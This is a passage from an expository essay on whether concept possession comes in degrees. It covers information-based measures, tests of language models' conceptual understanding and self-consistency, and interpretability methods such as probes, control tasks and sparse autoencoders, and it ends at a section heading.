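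### How much help a thinker needs

In *The End of Radical Concept Nativism*, the cognitive scientists Rule and Piantadosi (2025) measure degrees of concept possession without choosing a list of inferences. They dispute Fodor's argument that people cannot learn new concepts, so that nearly all the concepts they express with single words, even CARBURETOR, must be innate. They object that Fodor treats possession as all or nothing, and propose asking how much information a thinker must take in from outside before she can represent a concept.

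They explain the idea with word processors that can all display the text of J. R. R. Tolkien's *The Hobbit*. They measure information in bits. One bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely, and picking one of N equally likely options takes log₂ N bits. Allowing for the regularities of English, they estimate that the text contains about 587,000 bits.

A program with only an ordinary keyboard has to get practically all of that from the typist. A program with a single button for the whole book already contains the text, so the user only has to decide to press it. A third has 19 unlabelled buttons, one for each chapter, so the user must supply their order. There are 19! possible orders (19 × 18 × 17 and so on down to 1), so specifying one takes log₂ 19!, or about 57 bits. A fourth has a button for each of roughly 4,850 sentences.

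| Program | Bits the user must supply | Share of the text it possesses |
|---|---|---|
| Keyboard only | about 587,000 | close to 0% |
| A button for each sentence | about 52,393 | about 91% |
| A button for each chapter | about 57 | about 99.99% |
| One button for the book | close to 0 | close to 100% |

Rule and Piantadosi give 36,316 bits for the sentence buttons and a share of 94%. But 36,316 is the natural logarithm of 4,850!, while their figure for the chapters is a logarithm to base 2, as bits require. Using base 2 for both gives 52,393 bits, which leaves 534,607 of the 587,000 in the program, or about 91%. This error does not affect their argument, since the programs stay in the same order.

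For a concept c, they write T(c) for the total information needed to specify it and R(c) for the amount that a particular thinker must extract from her environment to represent it. Then:

Degree of possession of c = T(c) − R(c)

The difference is what the thinker must already have contributed herself. Someone thinking about carburetors now needs no further information, so R is 0 and she fully possesses the concept for now. A mind that has to build CARBURETOR from the simplest possible operations needs about as much information as the concept contains, so its degree of possession is close to 0. R can also exceed T. Rule and Piantadosi suggest that this happens with RELATIVITY, because people have to overcome a tendency to think of space and time as Newton did. They call such concepts "anti-possessed". R is infinite for the mechanism that a bird, the indigo bunting, uses to learn to find north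 from the stars, because no amount of information would let that mechanism represent a carburetor.

In this last case, only thinkers with a finite R can represent the concept, but that does not establish a yes-or-no fact about who has it, because even a newborn can come to think about carburetors, given enough years and a course in car repair. Rule and Piantadosi quote the psychologist Susan Carey, who points out that if this kind of potential were enough for possession, even the fiercest opponents of innate ideas would have to agree that people have all their concepts at birth. Defining possession as an ability to have certain thoughts runs into the same problem, since it has to mean an ability to have them without too much help, and help comes in degrees. This is a better argument for graded possession than a score on ten inferences, because it does not depend on a teacher's choice of questions.

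However, the measure grades how readily a thinker can bring a concept to mind, not how well she can reason with it. While the pupil is thinking that 7 is prime, R is 0 and she fully possesses PRIME NUMBER, even if she has no idea what follows from that. We cannot work out what R is at other times from her scores of 8 and 5.

The measure is a difference in bits, so having half of a 1,000-bit concept counts as a greater degree of possession than having all of a 200-bit concept. Rule and Piantadosi welcome this result because they find it odd to say that a program possesses a long novel and a haiku equally. The proportion of each concept that a person has is usually more informative for comparing their grasp of the two.

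T(c) depends on the language used to specify the concept. Rule and Piantadosi reply that, on standard definitions, the values of T(c) in any two such languages differ by at most a fixed constant. That constant may be negligible for a long book, but for a short definition, like that of a prime number, it could be larger than T(c). The pupil's degree of possession might then change a great deal with the choice of language.

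To calculate T(c) or R(c), one must also say which concept c is. With *The Hobbit* this is easy, because one can open a copy of the book. The pupil's written answers fit PRIME NUMBER OR 1 better than PRIME NUMBER. Suppose that when she hears "prime", she has a 3/4 chance of calling up PRIME NUMBER OR 1, a 1/8 chance of calling up PRIME NUMBER, and a 1/8 chance of calling up something else. Selecting an option of probability p takes log₂(1/p) bits of information, so less probable options take more. She therefore needs 3 bits to select PRIME NUMBER and about 0.4 to select PRIME NUMBER OR 1. If each concept contains 40 bits in total, she possesses PRIME NUMBER to degree 37 and PRIME NUMBER OR 1 to degree 39.6.

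These numbers compare her access to two concepts that someone else has already distinguished. They do not determine which of the two she expresses when she says "7 is prime". If she expresses the one she possesses more, she would be right by her own concept to call 1 prime, which is the kind of result that Burge's arthritis example was meant to exclude. The example also raises a separate problem for the measure. Burge's patient and his counterpart are the same inside, so they perform the same computations. If concepts are computations, as Rule and Piantadosi assume, the two men have the same concept. If Burge is right that they have different ones, T(c) − R(c) can be calculated only after something outside the men has settled which concept each has.

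## 2022 to 2026: language models as measured cases of partial competence

The pupil's scores of 8 and 5 are invented, and no real teacher could collect a complete record of what such a pupil would do, because pupils get tired, remember yesterday's questions and learn from the test itself. A language model with fixed weights does none of this, so researchers can put the same question to it in a thousand separate conversations, change one word, and compare the answers. Millière and Buckner (2026) suggest in *The Philosophy of Language Models* that philosophers can see these systems as "thought experiments brought to life".

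A critic can also say that a model has no concepts at all, whatever its scores, because it has processed only text. This doubt does not arise for the pupil, since everyone agrees that she has thoughts and the only question is whether some of them contain PRIME NUMBER.

### Learning a concept's role from text

The linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued in 2020 that nothing can learn meaning from the form of language alone. Their example, retold in the textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026), is an octopus that taps the cable between two islands, learns the patterns in the messages, and begins to impersonate one of the islanders. It manages small talk but fails when the other islander needs help against a bear.

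Piantadosi and Hill (2022), in *Meaning without reference in large language models*, replied with an argument from conceptual role:

1. Many meaningful words have no clear referent. "Perpetual motion machine" is meaningful although there are no such machines.
2. What gives these words their meaning is their conceptual role, which consists in relations to other concepts.
3. People rely on those relations when they write, so text is full of evidence about them.
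4. A network that learns to predict text can therefore learn the relations, and the performance of language models suggests that they do.
5. So language models probably capture important aspects of meaning.

The argument suits PRIME NUMBER particularly well because nobody has ever seen a prime number and mathematics books contain the definition, the theorems and thousands of worked examples. But Piantadosi and Hill also hold that one can establish what a model means only by examining how its internal states relate to each other, because conceptual role consists in those relations. So on their view, a test score does not prove that a model has or lacks a concept.

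One objection is that a role made up only of relations between words is incomplete. Millière and Buckner point out that Ned Block, who developed conceptual role theory, included links to perception and action in a concept's role. *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) likewise holds that even a theory based on inference has to connect language with the world somewhere, as when someone points and says "this is a cat". Such connections matter more for CAT than for PRIME NUMBER, though children usually learn numbers by counting things.

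Millière and Buckner also ask whether a model that has learnt statistical correlations makes inferences or only simulates them. It may have learnt that "5 divides 35" often comes before "so 35 is not prime" without treating the first as a reason for the second. Søgaard (2025), in *Do Language Models Have Semantics?*, answers that models are too small to memorise most of their training text, so they must have found more general relations, such as that cars are vehicles. This is a good reply to the charge of memorising, but it does not show that a model treats anything as a reason. However, it is also not obvious what further test would show that a pupil does.

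Even if models learn conceptual roles, we still have to decide which relations a model must have learnt before it shares a concept with us, and this is as hard to decide about a model as it was about the pupil.

### What the system is for

Patrick Butlin proposed in 2021 that whether a machine shares our concepts depends on its function. On his account, to have a concept such as RASH, a system must use internal states that represent rashes and be able to recombine them with others, as Evans's generality constraint demands. What a state represents depends on what the whole system is supposed to do.

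The function of GPT-3, a 2020 model, was to continue texts. It could correctly answer that Richard I was king of England before John, but this only required it to represent that sentences to this effect are common. A medical chatbot has to find out whether the user has a rash and recommend what to do about it, so it needs states that represent rashes. Although the chatbot has never seen or felt a rash, Butlin treated it as a case of partial understanding. Like Burge's patient, it can have the concept of a rash because it uses a language that other speakers understand better.

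On this account, a chatbot that makes many mistakes about rashes may have the concept RASH, while a text predictor that makes none lacks it. Søgaard objects that the account separates identical systems. Suppose a company trains a copy of a text predictor further to turn it into a chatbot, but the training changes nothing because the network was already as good as it could be. The copy is still identical to the original, yet only the copy would have the concept. Butlin could answer that the two men in Burge's example were also identical inside. But those men lived in different communities, whereas the two networks might serve the same users and differ only in the history of their files. It is hard to believe that this difference could determine which network has RASH.

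Almotahari (2025), in *Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI*, argues that present models cannot rely on a community in Burge's way because they do not belong to one. Almotahari also argues that understanding a sentence takes more than mastering its inferences. Someone who can sort the final positions of chess games into wins and losses does not understand winning unless she also knows that players aim to win. Similarly, to understand what it is for an English sentence to be true, a speaker must know how to let truth guide what she tells people. This requires a disposition to get things right for the listener, which Almotahari regards as a form of respect that calls for respect in return. If a chatbot had this disposition, the argument goes, we would owe it an apology for closing the window mid-answer. Since we owe it none, it lacks the disposition and so does not understand what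 truth is, which casts doubt on whether it can know what a sentence means.

Almotahari offers this as a challenge that defenders of language models must meet. The challenge would apply equally to a model that never made a mistake, so it cannot explain why partial competence should be a hard case. It also assumes that people can wrong any system with a stable disposition to inform them accurately. A chatbot might have that disposition without having feelings that could be hurt. It is unclear why understanding truth should require more than this disposition, though Almotahari would say that the disposition is not real respect.

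### Keystone questions

If a model can have concepts, the next questions are which ones it has and whether tests written for people can show this. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) begins by explaining why short exams work for people. People misunderstand a concept in only a few regular ways, so a few good questions can rule all of them out. For example, someone who thinks that the lines of a haiku have 5, 8 and 5 syllables will get every haiku wrong in the same way.

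Mancoridis and colleagues make this precise. Let X be the set of all strings of text relevant to a concept, such as possible definitions and examples. An interpretation is a function f that assigns 1 to each string it counts as valid and 0 to each string it does not. Call the correct interpretation f\*, and let F_h be the set of interpretations that humans might have. A *keystone set* is then a minimal set S of strings such that:

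if f is in F_h and f(x) = f\*(x) for every x in S, then f = f\*.

Suppose, for example, that people misunderstood "prime" in only three ways:

| Interpretation | Is 1 prime? | Is 2 prime? |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | no | yes |
| Counts 1 as prime | yes | yes |
| Confuses "prime" with "odd" | yes | no |
| Leaves out 2 | no | no |

Only the correct interpretation answers "no, yes", so the two questions together form a keystone set, though neither would be enough alone. The pupil gets the question about 1 wrong. A model might answer both questions correctly and then say that 7 is not prime, a mistake no one in the table would make. Its answers would match f\* on the whole keystone set, but its interpretation would not be f\*. Mancoridis and colleagues call this *potemkin understanding*, after the fake villages that were only façades.

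Keystones therefore work only if the list of possible misunderstandings is short. If the list included interpretations like Kripke's quus, no small set of questions would be a keystone, even for people. The framework assumes that people do not think in such ways. A teacher can reasonably assume this, but the assumption cannot be used against the sceptic.

### The 2025 results

Mancoridis and colleagues chose 32 concepts: 12 literary techniques, 9 concepts from game theory and 11 psychological biases. They used a correct definition as the keystone. Seven models defined each concept: Llama-3.3, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2-VL. The researchers judged 211 of the 224 definitions (94.2%) correct.

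Three tasks then measured how often the models failed to use concepts they had correctly defined. In the classification task, a model said whether an example fell under the concept. In the generation task, it produced an example that met extra requirements, such as a slant rhyme about friendship. In the editing task, it changed an example so that it did or did not fall under the concept, for instance by completing a haiku with a missing part.

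The published failure rates use two scales. A model that guesses gets half of the classification questions right, so the researchers doubled the error rate there to make 1 equal to guessing. They did not double the other two rates:

| Task | Published rate | Share of answers that were wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Classifying | 0.55 | about 27.5% |
| Generating | 0.40 | 40% |
| Editing | 0.40 | 40% |

The models got nearly three quarters of the classifications right, though 0.55 looks like the worst result. Failure rates also varied widely by subject. Gemini 2.0 failed every generation task in game theory but only 18% of those on psychological biases.

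Some of these failures may have little to do with the concept. A model constructing a game also had to meet numerical requirements, so it could have the concept and still get a number wrong. One requirement for symmetric games was that no number appear twice among the two players' payoffs. Taken literally, this is impossible, because both players in a symmetric game get the same payoff when they choose the same strategy. This could affect at most 7 of the 224 generated answers, so the overall rate would hardly change.

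It is also doubtful that defining a concept shows that one has it, since a pupil can recite a definition without being able to use it. When Mancoridis and colleagues added classification questions to the test, the models that passed did only modestly better on further questions. This answers part of the worry, because those models had already applied the concept correctly several times.

The best-known example in "Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models" (2025) concerns the ABAB rhyme scheme, in which the first line rhymes with the third and the second with the fourth. GPT-4o explains the scheme correctly but then fills a gap in a poem with a word that does not rhyme. When asked, it recognises that the word does not rhyme.

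In another example, Claude correctly answers that two people who share great-grandparents but not grandparents are second cousins. It then writes its own question: if my father's grandfather and your mother's grandfather were brothers, how are we related? It correctly answers that we are third cousins. The brothers are our great-grandfathers, so their parents are our great-great-grandparents, and people whose closest shared ancestors are great-great-grandparents are third cousins. But when the researchers show Claude this answer in a new conversation and ask whether it is correct, Claude rejects it.

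These examples are hard to fit into the framework, which assigns each model a single interpretation f that gives each string either 1 or 0. GPT-4o in effect gives its own poem a 1 when writing it and a 0 when checking it, and no function can give the same string both values. The model may have one interpretation and have misapplied it, or there may be no single interpretation to find.

To measure how common such conflicts are, Mancoridis and colleagues asked nine models to produce examples and non-examples of each concept and then classify them. The classifications contradicted the models' earlier output in about 11% of cases, which the published score doubles to 0.22. GPT-4o scored 0.64 and o3-mini only 0.03. In another test, models wrote new questions on a topic they had answered correctly, answered them, and graded the answers. The grades differed from the expected ones about 31% of the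 time, a doubled score of 0.62. The researchers call this a lower bound on misunderstanding, since either the answer or the grade must be wrong. That holds only if every such error is a misunderstanding, and someone can lose count of the generations in a family tree while still understanding what a cousin is.

### Writer and judge

These scores describe models from 2024 and early 2025. *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (Mancoridis and Hitzig, June 2026) reports tests of ten later or more widely used models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro Preview, on 491 concepts. The tests were different, so the two sets of scores do not show whether models have improved. Developers have since released newer models.

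In each test, a model produces something meant to have a certain property and then judges whether the result has it. In one test, it rewrites a multiple-choice question so that "none of the above" becomes the correct answer, then answers the new question. Mancoridis and Hitzig correct for chance with the formula (C − p)/(1 − p), where C is the rate of agreement between the model's output and its later judgment, and p is the rate that guessing would produce. With yes-or-no questions, a model with 90% agreement scores (0.9 − 0.5)/0.5 = 0.8.

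GPT-5.2 scored 0.86 when it had to recognise its own valid examples of a concept, but only 0.13 on the "none of the above" test, which is not reliably better than chance. The low score might mean that it rewrote the questions badly or answered them badly. The difference between the scores does show that agreement between a model's two roles depends heavily on the form of the task.

The disagreement is also not mainly random. Mancoridis and Hitzig ran 200 of the tests five times each, and on average 92.3% of the runs matched the most common result for that test. If each result were decided by a coin toss, the average would be about 69%. A model that contradicts itself on a question will usually do so again, much as the pupil would keep doing worse aloud.

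On a set of medical mistakes that doctors had confirmed, the more consistent models repeated more of the mistakes. Within a single model, however, consistency on a concept did not predict mistakes about it. Mancoridis and Hitzig acknowledge that their measure may partly reflect a model's tendency to approve whatever it reads, which would also lead it to approve mistakes.

Consistency and correctness are evidence about different things. Suppose a pupil always counts 1 as prime, both when she lists primes and when she checks a list. Her consistency supports the claim that she has one definite interpretation of "prime", and her error suggests that it may not be the standard one. We have less reason to think that a model has a single interpretation if it contradicts itself.

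### Facts a model cannot reverse

In 2023, Lukas Berglund and colleagues reported a failure that shows how a contradiction can arise without any lack of understanding. They found that models which had learnt facts in the form "A is B" often could not infer "B is A". For example, a model might name a celebrity's parent but be unable to name the celebrity when given the parent. The researchers called this the *reversal curse*, and it looked like a failure to grasp what it is to be someone's parent.

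According to van Duijn and colleagues, the failure affects only facts that a model stored in its weights during training. The model can easily reverse a fact in the text it is given. Like Elga and Rayo's Jack, who could not name the person in 23-H, the model need not lack any concept. It can retrieve the stored information only when given a particular part of the fact.

### Slips, people and prompts

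The usual defence of an uneven model relies on the linguist Noam Chomsky's distinction between competence and performance, which allows that a model may have an ability and still fail to show it. A child may fail a test because she does not understand the instructions, though she has the ability it was meant to measure. Van Duijn and colleagues describe a similar case, in which a model that has not yet been trained to converse cannot give its answer in the required format but still assigns a higher probability to the right one. Millière and Buckner add that a model may also pass a test without having the ability, only because the questions were in its training data.

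This defence concerns how well we can know whether a model has a concept. It assumes a competence behind the scores, so it cannot show that one exists. To support it in a particular case, one has to name an obstacle, remove it, and see whether the failure disappears. The reversal curse passes this test. GPT-4o's poem might pass too, since choosing a rhyme while composing a line is harder than checking one. Nobody has yet named an obstacle that would explain all the classification errors of 2025.

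Suppose a model kept making some errors after researchers had removed every obstacle they could think of. On Fodor's view, there could still be a hidden fact about whether the model has the concept. But if having a concept consists in being disposed to draw certain inferences, the scores would not be evidence of any fact beyond those dispositions. Whether the model had the concept would then depend on how many of the dispositions are enough, and that question may have no exact answer.

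Others reply that people are inconsistent too, as the market children in Kolkata and Wason's card problem show. Mancoridis and colleagues give examples of mistakes that they think no one who understood the concept would make, but they did not give the same tasks to a group of people. For the psychological biases, they counted an answer as right if it matched what at least two of three psychologists said, and people who can define a bias might often disagree with that majority. So it is unclear how much the models' 27.5% exceeds what people would get.

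If inconsistency were enough to show that there is no fact about what a thinker means, there would be no fact about what most people mean either. This reply removes an argument against there being a fact, but doesn't show that there is one. A talk from January 2026, *How would we know if a machine "has concepts"?*, suggests that the more important difference is that models fail in a pattern unlike that of any natural intelligence. An unfamiliar pattern makes human exams a poor guide to what a model can do. It would count against the model's having concepts only if having them required failing in human ways, and van Duijn and colleagues warn against dismissing an ability because a machine achieves it differently.

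Finally, prompts change results. A clumsy question can hide what a model can do, but this is an obstacle like any other, and researchers can reword the question. Other effects are harder to blame on wording. McCoy and colleagues report that GPT-4 decoded messages in a simple code 51% of the time when the solution was a likely sentence, and 13% when it was an unlikely one. Later models that reason step by step do much better, but the likelihood of the answer still affects them.

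This is a problem for the view that having a concept is relative to a context. Writing and speech are natural contexts for testing a pupil, but questions whose answer is an improbable sentence hardly form a context in that sense. If every such difference counted, there would be almost as many contexts as prompts. A theory that identifies having a concept with having certain dispositions needs a criterion for which prompts matter. If several equally reasonable criteria give different verdicts, on that theory there may be no yes-or-no fact about whether a model has the concept, for the same reason as with the pupil's pass marks.

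Piantadosi and Hill consider the relations among a model's internal states decisive, and even a complete record of the model's answers would not show them. Two models could score identically on every test of rhyme even if one used the same internal states to write and check rhymes and the other used a separate mechanism for each task.

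## 2016 to 2026: how concept-like features are located, and in what sense they are graded

To find out how a model arrives at its answers, researchers have to connect its activations with something people can name. With a probe, a method common since about 2016, they choose a property in advance and look for it in the activations. With a sparse autoencoder, they train a second network to break the activations into parts and then work out what each part responds to. Both methods produce graded scores, which readers might take as the degree to which the model has a concept.

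### Probes and control tasks

Suppose researchers want to know whether a model's activations carry the information that a number is prime. They give the model thousands of sentences that mention numbers. For each number they record the activations at that point, a list x that may have thousands of entries, and the correct label, "prime" or "not prime". A *linear probe* turns x into a single score:

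score = w · x + b

The list w contains one weight for each entry of x. To get w · x, one multiplies each entry by its weight and adds up the results. Adding b gives the score, and a score above zero counts as "prime". If x had just three entries, (2, −1, 0.5), with w = (1.5, 0.5, −2) and b = −0.5, the score would be 3 − 0.5 − 1 − 0.5 = 1, so the probe would classify the number as prime. Training adjusts w and b to fit the labels and leaves the language model unchanged. The researchers then test the probe on new sentences.

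A probe's high accuracy can be misleading. Only 25 of the whole numbers up to 100 are prime, so a probe that always answered "not prime" would be right 75% of the time. Using equal numbers of primes and non-primes solves that problem, but if 7 appears hundreds of times in the training sentences, the probe can still learn to recognise 7 and memorise its label, whether or not the model treats 7 as prime.

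To detect this, Hewitt and Liang (2019, *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*) gave each word a random label that stayed the same in every sentence. For numbers, one could toss a coin for each, so that 7 and 8 might get "heads" and 9 "tails". A probe can succeed at this *control task* only by memorising each number's label. The probe's *selectivity* is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. A probe that scores 92% on primes and 85% on the coin tosses has a selectivity of 7 points, so memorising could explain most of its success.

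Hewitt and Liang compared two probes that identified parts of speech, such as noun and verb, from the activations of an early language model called ELMo:

| Probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 points |
| Small neural network | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 points |

Without the control scores, the probes would look equally good. Two of ELMo's layers also rank differently by selectivity than by accuracy. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on the first layer (97.2% against 96.6%) but more selective on the second (31.4 points against 26.0).

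Low selectivity does not prove that the activations lack the property. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports that a probing method scored 74.48% on a control task, less than 20 points below its score on the real task, although other tests suggested it was highly selective. The paper questions the assumption that a control score reflects only the probe's own learning. If that were true, the probe would score equally well on the control task whatever activations it received, but random labels are easier to memorise when the activations make each word easy to identify.

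### Probes that do the work themselves

The software engineer Sean Goedecke raises a more basic objection in *AI interpretability has the same problems as philosophy of mind*. He imagines using a probe as large as GPT-4 on a tiny language model that cannot answer questions about what Bob thinks Anna knows. The probe might still find a pattern in the model's activations that marks beliefs about beliefs, because the information in the text passes through the model and the probe is powerful enough to interpret it. Similarly, Goedecke cannot recognise German verbs, but a mind-reader who knew German could combine his responses to the letters to find a pattern in his brain that occurs whenever he sees a German verb.

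Hewitt and Liang point out that if activations preserve everything in the input, a strong enough probe with enough data can learn any task from them. For example, activations that only record the digits of 91 contain enough information to work out that 91 is 7 × 13. A strong probe could do the division itself, in which case its success would be no evidence about whether the model has the concept PRIME NUMBER.

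Researchers therefore keep their probes simple, and a linear probe has little room for doing arithmetic. But even a linear probe can pick up information that the model never uses. To find out whether the model uses it, they have to intervene. If d is a direction of length 1 in the space of activations, d · x is the amount of x that lies along it. *Ablation* removes that amount, and *steering* adds a chosen amount c:

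ablation: x becomes x − (d · x)d

steering: x becomes x + cd

The rest of the model then runs as usual. Suppose steering the activations for 9 along the "prime" direction makes the model answer that nothing except 1 and 9 divides 9. The direction would then affect what the model infers about a number, as well as carrying information about it that a probe can detect. In Goedecke's case, strengthening the pattern the mind-reader found would presumably not make him treat a noun as a verb.

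Goedecke accepts this reply and concludes that we should not trust a pattern unless we can boost or reduce it and see what happens. An intervention that changes nothing is harder to interpret, because the model may have a second route to the same answer. A very strong intervention can put the network into a state that no text would produce, so we may learn little from it about how the network normally works.

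### Sparse autoencoders

A probe finds only what someone has thought to look for. Sparse autoencoders search more widely, but they rely on an assumption about how activations are built, the *linear representation hypothesis*. Zhang and McCoy (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, write it as a sum:

h = c₁ + c₂ + … + cₙ

Here h is the list of activations, and each c is the vector for one concept the network is representing at that moment. A network can have many more such vectors than neurons if the vectors overlap only slightly and few are in use at once. Researchers call this superposition, and it is one reason a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things.

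A sparse autoencoder tries to recover the terms of the sum. Its first half, the encoder, computes a strength for each feature i:

fᵢ = ReLU(wᵢ · x + bᵢ)

This is a linear probe's score, except that ReLU replaces negative scores with 0. A feature *fires* when its strength is above 0. The second half, the decoder, rebuilds the activations by multiplying each feature's direction dᵢ by its strength and adding up the results, along with a fixed vector b′:

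x̂ = b′ + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₘdₘ

Training tries to make the following loss as small as possible, on average over many texts:

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁‖d₁‖ + f₂‖d₂‖ + … + fₘ‖dₘ‖)

The first term is the squared distance between the real activations and the rebuilt ones. The second term adds to the loss for every feature that fires, in proportion to the feature's strength, the length of its direction, and λ. Without this term, the autoencoder could rebuild x accurately by using a great many features at once, few of which would mean anything on their own. With λ = 5, a feature that fires at 0.4 along a direction of length 1 adds 2 to the loss, so using it lowers the total loss only if it reduces the squared distance by more than 2. The second term includes the lengths ‖dᵢ‖ because the autoencoder could otherwise shrink the term without changing its output, by making its strengths tiny and its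 directions long.

In the best-known use of the method, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, trained three sparse autoencoders on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, a model made by their employer, Anthropic. The autoencoders had about 1, 4 and 34 million features. On average, fewer than 300 features fired on each token (a word or piece of a word), and together they accounted for at least 65% of the variation in the activations. About 65% of the features in the largest autoencoder never fired in a sample of 10 million tokens.

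The features have no names after training. To name one, researchers look at the texts on which it fires most strongly and propose a description, which they then have to test.

### The Golden Gate Bridge feature

One feature in the largest dictionary fired most strongly on mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge. The later paper version of the report, *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026), describes three kinds of test.

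**Specificity** concerns whether the bridge is present when the feature fires. Another model, Claude 3 Opus, rated how well about 1,000 examples matched the feature's description, from 0 (irrelevant) to 3 (a clean match). Examples that made the feature fire strongly matched well, while those that made it fire more weakly often involved other San Francisco landmarks, similar bridges or monuments.

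**Sensitivity** is whether the feature fires when the bridge is present. This is harder to measure, because it requires an unbiased sample of everything people write about the bridge. As a basic check, the researchers used the first sentence of the bridge's Wikipedia article in languages including Chinese, Russian and Greek. In each language, this feature fired more strongly on average than any other. It also fired on pictures of the bridge, although the autoencoder was trained only on text. These checks do not measure what share of mentions the feature misses.

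**Causal effect** is how the model's behavior changes when researchers alter the feature. When they fixed the feature at ten times its highest normal value, the model began to describe itself as the Golden Gate Bridge.

*Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* objects to the name of the Golden Gate Bridge feature because the feature usually fires weakly, on text that has nothing to do with the bridge. Templeton and colleagues reply that the strongest activations affect behaviour most. But a participant in the discussion under that post points out that a later feature might combine weak firing of the bridge feature with weak positive sentiment. Nobody could understand that later feature without knowing what the weak firing does.

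The causal test is weaker evidence of a concept than it looks. When the feature was amplified, the model described itself as the Golden Gate Bridge, but a person who thinks about the bridge does not infer that she is the bridge. The result shows that the feature makes the output more about the bridge, but not that the model uses the feature to draw the inferences that go with the concept.

A feature for errors in computer code provides better evidence of that. It fired on the misspelt variable "rihgt" in three programming languages, but not on the same misspelling in ordinary English, and it also fired on division by zero. When the researchers strengthened it while the model was reading correct code, the model produced an error message. When they gave it a large negative value on faulty code, the model predicted the output the code would have given without the bug. Those are roughly the consequences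 one would draw from "this code has a bug" and "this code has no bug". In another test the model rewrote the code correctly, though *Scaling Monosemanticity* reports that this depended on details of the prompt.

### Four things that come in degrees

When researchers call a feature or representation "graded", they may be talking about any of four quantities:

- *firing strength*: how strongly the feature fires on a particular input
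- *decodability*: how well a probe can read the property off the activations
- *coverage*: the share of the property's instances on which the feature fires
- *dependence*: how much the model's behaviour changes when someone removes the feature

These can come apart. In the following invented example, two networks each have one feature that researchers have named "prime":

| Quantity | Network A | Network B |
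|---|---|---|
| Firing strength on 7, as a share of the feature's maximum | 95% | 20% |
| Decodability: real minus control accuracy | 90 − 60 = 30 points | 95 − 87 = 8 points |
| Coverage of primes | 25% | 90% |
| Dependence: fall in correct answers about primes after ablation | 1 point | 35 points |

Network A's feature fires strongly on a few familiar primes. Information about the other primes is spread over the rest of the layer, so a probe that reads the whole layer does well and removing the feature has little effect. Network B's feature fires weakly but on nearly every prime, and the network relies on it. B's decodability is low only because its layer makes each number so easy to identify that the probe can memorise random labels too. A scores higher on two of the quantities and B on the other two, so someone who wanted to say which network has more of PRIME NUMBER would first have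 to choose among the quantities.

Firing strength is the least plausible candidate for a degree of possession, because it changes from one word to the next. Strong firing might indicate high confidence or a typical example. An ostrich is a less typical bird than a robin, but people don't have the concept BIRD to a lower degree when they think about ostriches. Firing strength also depends on λ, the penalty that researchers put on firing during training. In the simplest case, one feature with a direction of length 1 has to reproduce an amount a, and training chooses the firing strength f that minimises (a − f)² + λf. The minimum is at f = a − λ/2, or at 0 if that is negative. If a is 4, the feature fires at 3.5 when λ is 1 and at 1.5 when λ is 5, although the network's activations are the same in both cases. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of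 the field, call this the shrinkage effect and describe newer designs that avoid it.

The ELMo results show that decodability depends on the choice of probe and control. Decodability also measures how easily an outsider can extract the information, which doesn't establish that the system itself can use it. In Goedecke's example, the mind-reader could easily extract the German verbs, but they were useless to Goedecke himself.

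Coverage is closer to what a teacher tests, since it resembles the share of examples that a pupil classifies correctly. But recognising primes is only part of inferential competence. A feature could fire on every prime below 1,000 without helping the network infer anything from "n is prime".

Unlike the other three, dependence takes account of use. But a network with two separate routes to its answers about primes would lose little if researchers removed either one. By this measure, it would have less of the concept than a network with a single fragile route, which seems backwards. Anyone who treats dependence as the degree of possession also has to choose which behaviour to count, just as the teacher had to choose her ten inferences.

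A further measure applies to many concepts at once. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction*, showed LLaMA3-70B some solved examples, then gave it a description, such as "Earth's natural satellite", and had it supply the word. They recorded the activations for each concept and compared every concept with every other to map their similarities. As the number of examples rose from one to 24, the map's correlation with the map from 120 examples rose from 0.80 to 0.97. This is some evidence that the relations among a model's concepts, which Piantadosi and Hill consider decisive, stay much the same from one context to another. But the correlation measures the degree of agreement between whole maps, and two maps of thousands of concepts could agree almost perfectly even if one concept were badly out of place.

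### Splitting and absorption

To measure any of the four quantities, we have to know which feature we are measuring. Several results give reason to doubt that we do, at least for features from sparse autoencoders.

When researchers train a larger dictionary on the same activations, one feature often *splits* into several. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, found separate features for words that begin with a capital L and words that begin with a small l. Both features are easy to understand and either description may be useful, so the split need not be a fault. But each feature covers only part of what a single "starts with L" feature would cover, although the language model is the same.

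*Absorption* is harder to notice. Chanin and colleagues studied a feature that seemed to mark words beginning with S. It did so fairly well, scoring 0.81, where 1 would mean no misses and no false alarms. Yet it did not activate on the word "short", which the model could spell and a linear probe could classify. A different feature, for "short" and its variants, activated instead. Ablating this "short" feature reduced the model's preference for the letter S much more than ablating any other feature. But when the researchers first removed the part of the "short" feature that pointed in the probe's "starts with S" direction, ablating the rest had no significant effect. The "short" feature had therefore absorbed the information about the first letter.

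This happens because the loss function penalizes the total strength of the active features. Suppose "starts with S" and "short" have directions of length 1 at right angles. If both features fire at strength 1, the penalty is 2λ. A single feature can point along the sum of the two directions, which has length √2, and rebuild the activations equally well for a penalty of about 1.41λ. The autoencoder can therefore lower its loss by silencing the general feature whenever the specific one fires.

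Chanin and colleagues confirmed this with artificial data whose true features they knew. One feature was present 25% of the time and another 5%. When the two were independent, the autoencoder recovered both. But when the rarer feature occurred only together with the more common one, the autoencoder's version of the more common feature stopped firing whenever the rarer one was present, so it missed a fifth of that feature's occurrences. The researchers found absorption in every sparse autoencoder they tested on a language model.

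A feature can therefore fail to activate in a case that the model handles correctly. If we used the feature's coverage to measure how fully the model has the concept STARTS WITH S, "short" would count against the model, even though the model can spell the word and its activations carry the information that the word starts with S.

### Different dictionaries for the same model

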